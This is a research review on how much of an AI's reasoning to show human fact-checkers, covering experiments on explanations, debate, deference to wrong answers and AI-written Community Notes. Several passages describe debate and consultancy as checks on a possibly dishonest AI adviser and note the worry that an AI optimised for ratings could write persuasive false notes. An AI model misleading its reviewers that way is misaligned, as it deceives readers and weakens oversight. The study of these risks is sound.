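Once a claim goes to a person, a designer must still choose how much of the AI's work to show. Raters who saw the AI's suggested answers tended to correct fewer of its errors, but the AI can show other things too, and there is a plausible argument for each of the usual options.

| What the person sees | Why it should help |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The person can adopt a right answer without doing the work |
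| Confidence | The person knows when to check |
| Explanation | The person can look for flaws in the reasoning |
| Retrieved evidence | The person can weigh the sources without knowing the AI's conclusion |
| Explanations for both sides | The person can compare the two cases and find the weaker one |
| Step-by-step workflow | Each step is small enough to check |
| Debate | Each AI has a reason to point out the other's errors |

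### Explanations and the passages behind them

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations with evidence when ChatGPT was less than a year old. They split 80 crowdworkers into five groups and had each person judge 20 claims, half of them true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool people. One group saw only the claim. A second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a third saw ChatGPT's explanation of its verdict, a fourth saw both, and a fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

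| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

On average, people who read explanations were about as accurate as people who read the passages (74% versus 73%) and took less time per claim (one minute versus two and a half). But when the explanation was wrong, they were right less than half the time, and did worse than people who had seen only the claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they evidently didn't notice anything that made them look harder. Many said they found the explanation convincing because it quoted Wikipedia, even where the quotation or the reasoning was faulty.

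People who did catch a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and is buried in the Bronx. Today's models rarely contradict themselves so obviously, so their wrong explanations are probably harder to catch.

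Adding the passages to the explanation didn't solve the problem. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they were reading, but they were right on only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. That is lower than with passages alone, although the difference could be due to chance.

Showing people explanations for both sides removed their over-reliance on ChatGPT, but it also removed most of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. One false claim said that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim but made up a third-place ranking when arguing for it, and some readers believed the made-up ranking. About a quarter of the reasons people gave were that both explanations reached the same answer, which happened when ChatGPT failed to argue the side it was given. People would not have that clue with a model that can argue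 any side.

No display brought people above ChatGPT's own 78%.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a different task, checking details that an AI had extracted from articles. Each of the 162 participants checked 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals, and on average 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the whole article, the second had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and the third had an AI's explanation. The first two columns below follow from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

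| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 91% | 74% | 46 |
| Three passages | 84% | 81% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 40% | 25 |

Overall accuracy did not clearly differ between the three groups, ranging from 81% to 86%, so the average again did not show most of what happened.

The design probably made the explanations look worse than they would be in practice. Irons and colleagues told the AI to justify whatever answer it received, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. An AI free to disagree would presumably mislead people less.

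People judged answers surprisingly well from the passages, given that the search that found them used the AI's answer as its query, even when that answer was wrong. People may have rejected wrong answers because nothing in the passages supported them. That would also explain why they rejected 16% of the right answers, since the support for some of those may have been elsewhere in the article. When the answers were lists or summaries, people were most accurate with the whole article.

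### When the evidence is one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked whether explanations still matter when people can easily open the sources. They showed 208 crowdworkers eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open with a click. A third also saw an explanation of the verdict. Another third saw an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, such as a conflict between the two documents, and the rest saw no explanation. Participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

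| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the AI's uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

The differences between the groups could all be due to chance. Explanations did reduce how much people read. Among participants without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Even those lower figures are far above the 10% to 28% of people who clicked through to the evidence in earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, where it was behind links to other websites.

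Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence kept people from relying too much on the AI. That may be true, but every participant had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it.

The same applies to the certainty figure, though its effect is easier to see. The AI was right on half of the claims both when its certainty was high and when it was low, so the figure was useless as a guide. People still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and only 47% of the low-certainty ones. In tasks such as detecting deception, where an AI's confidence can be no better than chance, displaying it will steer people without informing them.

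In a pilot, Warren and colleagues asked people only whether each claim was true. People read the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to get them to engage with it. A newsroom might prefer the original question, because it wants the right verdict whether that comes from the person or the AI.

Participants also complained that they couldn't see where the documents came from, because the researchers had removed the source names. Some looked for other signs of quality and trusted documents that contained statistics. People seem to rely heavily on source names when they have them. In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues asked participants how they judge whether an article is reliable, and about 69% of the answers mentioned the source's reputation.

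### Explanations written by experts

The answers about source reputation appear to come from the experiment that Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) described in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*. 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists rated eight news items before and after seeing a truthfulness score that supposedly came from an AI. One group saw only the score. A second also saw a readability grade and highlights on emotional language and claims worth checking. A third saw the score with a short written explanation. The researchers set the scores themselves and took the explanations from human experts, so the experiment tested explanations better than most AI systems wrote at the time.

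The scores were right on six of the eight items, or 75%. Crowdworkers were right 73% of the time alone and 82% with the scores, so the combination was more accurate than either alone, which is called complementarity. Journalists went from 88% alone to 89% with the scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Crowdworkers who read the written explanations did nearly as well as the journalists.

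This is one of the better results for showing people a verdict, but the task made it easier to get. For the two wrong scores, Schmitt and colleagues chose items that were clearly true or clearly fake so that people could spot the error. Both groups followed the wrong scores less than the right ones, and journalists followed the wrong scores less than crowdworkers did. People would have less to go on if an AI made its mistakes on hard items. The later paper also found that accuracy varied more from person to person with written explanations. It concluded, less favorably, that explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful but did not consistently make people more accurate.

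### Checking a claim in steps

If people accept a wrong explanation because they take it in as a whole, having them check its parts might help. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 crowdworkers and ten claims, each of which an AI had split into three statements. For example, the AI split a claim about an international trade agreement into the statements that the agreement is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. The AI was right on seven of the ten claims.

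Everyone had the same documents from Wikipedia and gave a first answer before seeing the AI's verdict. The figures are averages over the claims.

| What people did | AI right | AI wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole claim, then saw the verdict | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Judged the whole claim, then saw the verdict and the AI's steps | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Checked each step, then saw the verdict and the AI's steps | 80% | 34% | 66% |
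| Checked each step and rated each document, then saw the verdict and the AI's steps | 74% | 32% | 62% |

The simplest display did best. Showing people the AI's steps without making them do the checking seems to have made its errors more persuasive. Relative self-reliance, which is how often people kept a correct first answer after seeing a wrong verdict from the AI, fell from 73% to 47%.

He and colleagues conclude that the full workflow can help when the AI is misleading, but the evidence for this is thin. People who checked each step did better than the group with the simplest setup on two of the three claims that the AI got wrong, but much worse on the third, and the two groups' averages are the same.

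Meanwhile, they lost accuracy where the AI was right. The largest drop, from 80% to 50%, was on a true claim about the naval service of Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief. The documents didn't contain enough to settle one of the claim's three steps. Having to answer each step makes people confront a gap that they might not notice, or might decide doesn't matter, when judging the whole claim.

People who judged the steps more accurately also did better on the final verdicts, at 70% compared with 58%. Careful checking may have improved their verdicts, or some people may just be better at both tasks. Asking everyone to rate the documents was meant to encourage care, but it made the work more mentally demanding and the answers worse.

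### Debate and consultancy

Debate is the most literal version of the idea that AI should reason and people should judge. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the person can question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so it represents an adviser the person can't assume is honest.

The early experiments used questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't make judges more accurate, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave debaters the text but hid it from the judges, who did better with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors with human consultants arose because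 the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used AI debaters and also hid the text from judges. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

Because the story is hidden from the judge, the judge learns something new whenever a debater quotes from it, and one well-chosen line may settle the question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives this explanation for debate's advantage in these tests. The gain therefore combines the benefit of hearing both sides with the benefit of seeing parts of the text. A fact-checker who can open the source already has the second benefit. When Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden information in a 2024 study with AI models as judges, debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

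Information is sometimes hidden from people in real work too, not just in experiments. If an AI has read ten thousand leaked documents and nobody in the newsroom has time to read them, the people there are in the same position as the judges in Michael and colleagues' study.

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on contested facts. They recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it, to judge claims about the disease. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with relevant sources to cite. Each session took about 11 minutes and had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions.

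| What judges faced | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| Consultant arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Across all sessions, judges ended up with the right answer 70% of the time with debate and 60% with consultancy. Debate had a clear advantage of 15 points among people who accepted the consensus, but its 5-point advantage among sceptics could be due to chance. People who accepted the consensus also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often with debate (9% of sessions) than with consultancy (23%).

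The 10-point advantage depends on how often the consultant is wrong. An honest consultant helped much more than a debate, and by these figures consultancy would have beaten debate if the consultant had been right more than about 70% of the time. The comparison also forces an AI to defend answers it might never give. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that this can make consultancy look weaker than it is, and prefers "open consultancy", in which the AI chooses its own answer. So the experiment supports using debate to protect against an adviser who may be lying, but not to replace one who is usually right.

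The study by Rahman and colleagues also gives little reason to insist on a human judge. When GPT-4o judged the debates itself, it was right 69.8% of the time, almost the same rate as people. When the researchers told it to take on the background and beliefs of the human participants, it was right at least 77% of the time.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without giving the debaters a text hidden from the judges. Instead, the debaters, copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had greater background knowledge than the judges of obscure scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, accuracy was roughly unchanged with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

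This is evidence that debate can help even when it doesn't give judges access to hidden text, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. The debate group started 10 points behind the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Its final lead of 9 points could be due to chance, because each group had only about 80 to 90 people. Two other groups read debates before discussing them. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

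Even after a debate, people's accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Five commercial AI models that answered the same questions without a debate were right 85% to 93% of the time, so anyone who trusted those models would have asked them instead. Debate is worth the effort only if people have a reason not to rely on those models, or if the question is too hard for any AI whose honesty they can check.

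### Choosing a display

Most of these experiments involve the same tradeoff as Jain and colleagues' study, where adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence helped only if the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The table shows how accurate the AI would have to be for other pairs of conditions to do equally well, again assuming that people's responses don't depend on the AI's accuracy.

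| Comparison | Change when the AI is right | Change when the AI is wrong | AI accuracy at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation instead of passages (Si and colleagues) | +8 points | −19 points | 70% |
| Explanation instead of passages (Irons and colleagues) | +14 points | −40 points | 74% |
| Consultant instead of debate (Rahman and colleagues) | +14 points | −33 points | 70% |

All these figures are so close partly by luck, since they come from small experiments with different tasks. But a tie somewhere in this range makes sense, because relying on the AI helps only if it is right more often than the person would be.

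A router that sends people the AI's least certain claims will usually send ones on which the AI's accuracy is below the point where passages and explanations work equally well. In the fact-checking study, the AI was right on only about 60% of the uncertain sentences. For claims like these, it is best to show passages with the names of their sources and a link to the whole document, and to leave out the AI's verdict and reasoning. By Si and colleagues' figures, at 60% accuracy this would produce about three more right answers per 100 claims than explanations would, but would take two and a half more hours of reading. Some newsrooms will not think the gain is worth the extra time.

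Above the tie, an explanation is faster and more accurate on average than passages, but using the AI alone is often better still, so explanations mainly suit cases where a law or an editor requires a person to decide. The tie also moves if some mistakes matter more than others. If missing an AI error is five times as bad as rejecting a right answer, the tie in Si and colleagues' experiment rises from 70% to about 92%, and passages become the better choice for many more claims.

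People who see less of the AI's reasoning also reject more of its good work. For every 1,000 answers checked in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people shown passages would catch about 120 more errors than people shown explanations, but would reject about 100 more correct answers. Showing passages instead of explanations makes sense if someone looks up the rejected answers, but not if those answers are dropped from the dataset.

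The AI should show its confidence only if someone has checked that it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on that kind of claim. A step-by-step workflow is worth trying only where the documents can settle every step, and even there nobody has shown that it works better than a plain verdict. Debate is the slowest option. At 11 minutes per claim, one person would need about 18 hours to judge 100 claims, compared with about four hours when reading passages at the pace of Si and colleagues' participants. If several people judge the same debate, they can probably vote without discussing it first. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 63% of judges were right after reading the debate and 62% after discussing it with one another.

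## Why people defer to wrong AI answers, and what reduces it

People who see an AI's verdict tend to follow it, even when it is wrong. How a designer can reduce this depends on the cause. Paying people may make them try harder if they follow the AI to save effort, but it won't help those who are already trying and mistake a fluent answer for a true one. People may also stop considering "I don't know" once an answer is available, stick with the first answer they see, or check the AI's answer with another AI that makes the same mistake. Some of these explanations have much better evidence than others.

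### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still withhold judgment when an AI offers an answer. Two of the three researchers had previously argued that people, unlike language models, can withhold judgment. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer, and it nearly always did.

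In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used saved wrong answers. There, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

In the other three experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the third experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Among those without the financial incentive, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 and cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10%. The confidence question may have encouraged guessing. The fourth experiment dropped it and reminded people of the incentive at every question. The fifth showed the AI's answer automatically.

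| Condition | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI on request, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| AI on request, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |
| AI shown automatically, no payment | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| AI shown automatically, payment | 14% | 7% | 79% |

The first four rows come from the fourth experiment and the last two from the fifth. The groups without AI did about as well in both experiments. The AI turned some "I don't know" responses into wrong answers, but the share of right answers also fell by more than half, so some people must have given wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone.

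Payment helped a little. People asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, more often declined to answer, and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would do less to encourage "I don't know" when the AI was available, but they found no clear difference. But most of the harm from access to the AI remained. At these rates, a paid participant who could ask the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for one who couldn't.

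### What always-wrong advice can show

Marcoccia and colleagues made the AI wrong, and they conclude that the fall in "I don't know" answers therefore can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. If the AI had usually been right, answering more questions would have been an improvement, and it would have been hard to tell sensible use from blind deference.

That goes a bit too far, because the participants didn't know the tool was unreliable. Someone whose usual chatbot is mostly right could reasonably expect the same of this one. Under the payment rule, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and paid participants with access to the AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average. Given that confidence, they were right to answer, but they had overestimated their chance of being correct.

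The design also can't show how much harm AI does in normal use. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often got the others right, so people using one of those models might have scored higher than people without AI. The experiments also can't show whether people can tell good advice from bad, because they hardly ever saw good advice. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people would say "I don't know" as rarely with an AI that is usually right. They probably would, since they had little reason to doubt that this one was.

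Even a good AI can harm a fact-checking team's work if it leads checkers to stop saying "I don't know," because they may then publish a confident wrong verdict on a claim they could have passed to a colleague.

### Effort, trust and tone

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 participants puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. Most participants could consult a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong one to others. In the first experiment, people without AI solved 46% of the puzzles, while people with access to it solved 71% when the AI was right and 32% when it was wrong.

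People who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. This figure overstates their deference, because many of them would have given the same obvious but wrong answer without the AI. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of over-reliance, although it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

In the second experiment, a time limit didn't make people defer more, which suggests they weren't deferring mainly to save effort. The half of participants who had only 30 seconds per puzzle consulted the AI on 50% of the puzzles and followed 72% of its wrong answers, compared with 54% and 75% for those without a limit. People who enjoy hard thinking resisted wrong advice better in the first experiment, but in the second this trait didn't predict who followed the AI. Trust in AI predicted who followed it in both experiments.

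Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 24% said they rarely or never did it. Some said that checking defeats the purpose of a fast tool, and others said they trusted the AI because it has access to the whole internet. About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, but this won't catch a plausible mistake.

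A friendly tone may also make people more trusting. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions after seeing a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time. Some participants got a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, which gave the same answers with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version. The effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right, so warmth may make people agree more whether or not the answer is correct. The evidence is fairly weak, because the effect on agreement across all the questions could be due to chance, and warmth did not clearly make people less accurate.

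### Checking one AI with another

In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 never did. The chatbot's correctness had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Checking seems to be mostly a personal habit, and people who trusted chatbots checked less.

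Some participants consulted a second AI, such as another chatbot or a search engine's AI summary. Those who did this more were more accurate when the first chatbot was right, but not detectably so when it was wrong. This is probably because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict and chatbots often make mistakes, so a second AI could easily repeat the first one's mistake. Participants who visited more ordinary web pages weren't more accurate either, perhaps because the wrong answers were also common in search results. These are only correlations, and people may search more when they are stuck.

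There is less evidence that people anchor on the first answer they see. Yazan and colleagues always showed the chatbot's answer first, so they couldn't test whether the order mattered. Marcoccia and colleagues found similar results whether the AI's answer appeared automatically or on request, but neither version required people to give their own answer first. The clinicians in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* benefited less from AI when they judged the case first, the opposite of what we would expect if they were anchoring on its answer.

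### Quiz teams that used AI well

Deference looks much less harmful in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a study of two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each game, each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one type of question, the human players agreed on a first answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, and then gave a final answer.

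| Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The people's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AIs on each question | 77.6% |
| The best of the people and both AIs on each question | 81.2% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams achieved complementarity by a demanding standard, because they beat a hypothetical judge who always knew which of their two AIs to believe. The figure in the final row is slightly higher than the one before it, so teams must sometimes have worked out a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first. The published version revises the figures slightly, to 81.4% for the final answers and 77.5% for the better AI.

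Yet people overruled both AIs in only 7.7% of their final answers. When they had no answer of their own, or had one they weren't confident in, they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. Most of their contribution came from choosing well between the two AIs.

These players had many advantages over the people who answered the film questions. They were experts, talked to one another, saw two AIs that often disagreed, and could learn over several rounds which AIs to believe. Their AIs were also often right. The question writers had targeted known weaknesses of both people and AI, which left more room for teamwork than usual. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show which of these differences mattered. Teams would probably have less to add to the answers of today's stronger models.

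Agreement could still mislead the teams. When one AI repeated a team's wrong first answer and the other AI had the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right first answer in more than 10% of cases. Across all right first answers, including those the AIs agreed with, teams abandoned 1.7%.

Teams also judged explanations by the wrong features, tending to choose those that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. An explanation that showed a good understanding of the question was a better sign that the AI was right. But an AI scored that understanding, and it may have given higher scores to explanations whose answers it had identified as correct.

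### Delegating without seeing the answer

On the other type of question, the first player to buzz got to answer, and an AI could buzz without asking its human teammates. A wrong answer could lose points and bar the whole team from trying the question again. People could control an AI only by muting it in advance. When one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a question about Christ, its team asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

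Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. Together, the teams got 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, although they muted at the best moment only 9% of the time. They acted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%, by almost ten questions on average.

People who delegate a question to an AI before seeing its answer need to know how reliable it is on that kind of question. Because they haven't seen the answer, a persuasive mistake can't sway them, but they also have no chance to catch it. People who see the answer before deciding whether to accept it can catch mistakes, but a quotation, a warm tone or a second AI that agrees may persuade them to accept a wrong answer.

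A newsroom can delegate the decision on some claims to AI, or it can show its fact-checkers the AI's verdict and ask them to accept or reject it. Doing one well doesn't guarantee doing the other well. In the tournament, muted AIs still made suggestions on the joint questions, and a newsroom could likewise use an AI as an adviser without trusting it to publish anything alone.

### After the AI is gone

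Depending on AI could also make people worse at judging things without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, an MIT Media Lab study, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again, then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose 21 points during the discussions, but the gain didn't carry over to the new items, on which accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

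Tiredness at the end of a 40-minute session would fit this decline better than a lasting loss of skill, and so would a habit of relying on the chatbot that wears off within two weeks. A lasting loss should also have shown up in the judgments people made at the start of each session, but those fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so we can't tell how much of the decline the chatbot caused.

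Still, people didn't learn to spot fakes. The decline was almost entirely on fake items, the ones a fact-checker most needs to catch. Yet 18 of the 67 people became more convinced over the month that the AI was teaching them.

How a chatbot helps may matter. Rani and colleagues found that when the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the discussion (a correlation of −0.18) but better on new ones afterwards (0.29). However, they examined 21 such strategies, so chance could easily produce one correlation as strong as 0.29.

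### Answering first

The best-known remedies make people think before they accept the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs, which they called "cognitive forcing", in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. The designs had people answer first, made them wait for the AI's answer, or showed it only on request. They reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

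Showing the AI's answer only on request did little to reduce deference in the film experiments, because most people requested it. People who answer first can compare their answer with the AI's, but they don't always stick with their own. In He and colleagues' experiment on checking claims in steps, people who saw only a plain verdict gave up 27% of their right first answers when the verdict was wrong. The quiz teams also answered first and resisted wrong suggestions well, but nobody tested how they would have done without answering first. The people in Rani and colleagues' study kept 99% of their right first answers, but the researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, so this is little evidence that people resist bad advice.

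Answering first also takes time, and it can make people defend a mistake, as the quiz teams did when one AI agreed with them. It is probably most useful where people are often right on their own and the AI's errors would do serious harm. A team can use the first answers to see what its people would have done without AI.

### Paying people to be right

Payment works better when people also find out whether they were right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%), so they hadn't just become more suspicious. Few other remedies have helped people both reject more wrong answers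 and accept more right ones.

Wrong advice still hurt them. The next table compares puzzles the AI got wrong with a single puzzle that each person solved without AI.

| Group | Right without AI | Right when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42% | 31% | −12 points |
| Payment and feedback | 64% | 46% | −19 points |

Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles overall but showed no sign of reducing over-reliance, and the experiment can't separate their effects. In Marcoccia and colleagues' study, which mentions no feedback, payment raised the share of right answers by only 5 to 7 points when the AI was available. Raters in Jain and colleagues' study still followed wrong verdicts despite bonus pay.

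### Warnings and training

Most people who see a general warning that AI can be wrong already know it. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents also marked the phrases they liked or disliked in sample messages. "AI can make mistakes" got about 1.5 likes for every dislike, while "Verify the results" got about four. The researchers recommend telling people exactly how to check an answer instead of repeating that the AI may be wrong. That is sensible, but the survey measured which phrases people liked and did not test whether they went on to check anything. In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters followed wrong verdicts even though they had been warned.

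Teaching people where the AI is weak seems more promising. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who said they knew more about AI and chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and no less accurate when it was right. But nobody had trained them, and they may have differed in other ways. The quiz teams muted AIs more often on topics where AI did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. When their two AIs disagreed, the teams went from picking the right one 27% of the time to 75% over the tournament, though some of that improvement could be due to easier questions in later rounds.

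Telling people how accurate the AI is may not be enough. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) reports two experiments in which 89 people took advice from seven artificial advisers and gave their own judgment too much weight, even when they knew how accurate they and the adviser were. They lost the most with the best advisers. They had trouble applying a general fact about an adviser to the case in front of them. Training should therefore probably consist of practice on real cases, including some that the AI gets wrong, with the right answer revealed after each one. A newsroom could draw these cases from its old fact-checks, then test the training by comparing trained and untrained staff on claims that neither group has seen.

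## AI in public fact-checking

The experiments so far usually ended once someone had entered a verdict. Public fact-checking also requires choosing which claims to check, publishing the results before the claims have spread, and convincing readers. The largest trial of AI in public fact-checking is on X, where AI drafts Community Notes and volunteers decide which ones appear.

### How volunteers approve a note

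Volunteers rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). With a simple average, whichever political camp had more raters could decide what everyone sees. X instead fits a formula to all the ratings, which Li and colleagues describe in their 2025 proposal for AI note writers:

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is how favourable ratings are in general, and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is. The algorithm infers the rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, and the note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ, from past ratings. Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) that these viewpoints align closely with the political left and right. The note's helpfulness score, *i*ₙ, is what remains after accounting for these other terms.

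Suppose *μ* and *i*ᵤ add up to 0.5 for every rater, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. If everyone on the left rates a note 1 and everyone on the right rates it 0, a note viewpoint of −0.5 accounts for all the ratings, and the helpfulness score is 0. The score is still 0 if nine in ten raters are on the left, which makes the average rating 0.9. If both sides give the note 0.8 on average, its score is 0.3. Only notes that score above a threshold appear publicly. The algorithm also pulls scores based on few ratings toward zero, so a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

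This tests agreement, so it can pass a false note that both sides believe and reject a true one that one side dislikes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, written by the team that runs the system, reports that an earlier study found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But that study came out before AI writers joined.

Li and colleagues warned that an AI trained to earn high ratings might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. They also feared that AI would overwhelm the raters with notes, discourage human writers and make notes bland and similar.

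### How AI notes compare with human ones

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. R Street's think-tank study, *AI Writers on Community Notes*, covers all notes over seven months, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all notes over a later three months. The studies reach opposite results on how often notes appear publicly.

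| Study | Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | Same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of this. X gave AI writers only posts that users had flagged, while people could write about any post. In Li and Bakker's study, human notes on flagged posts appeared twice as often as human notes in general. Comparisons of all notes therefore overstate how well AI does relative to people.

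Li and Bakker's raw figures overstate how well human notes did relative to AI notes, because AI writers had to wait for the flags. On posts with both kinds of note, people wrote 66% of theirs before the AI note appeared, and earlier notes collect more ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but real advantage for AI. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they rated the two equally 71% of the time, the AI note higher 16% of the time and the human note higher 13% of the time.

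The advantage also varied with raters' politics. Li and Bakker estimate that neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

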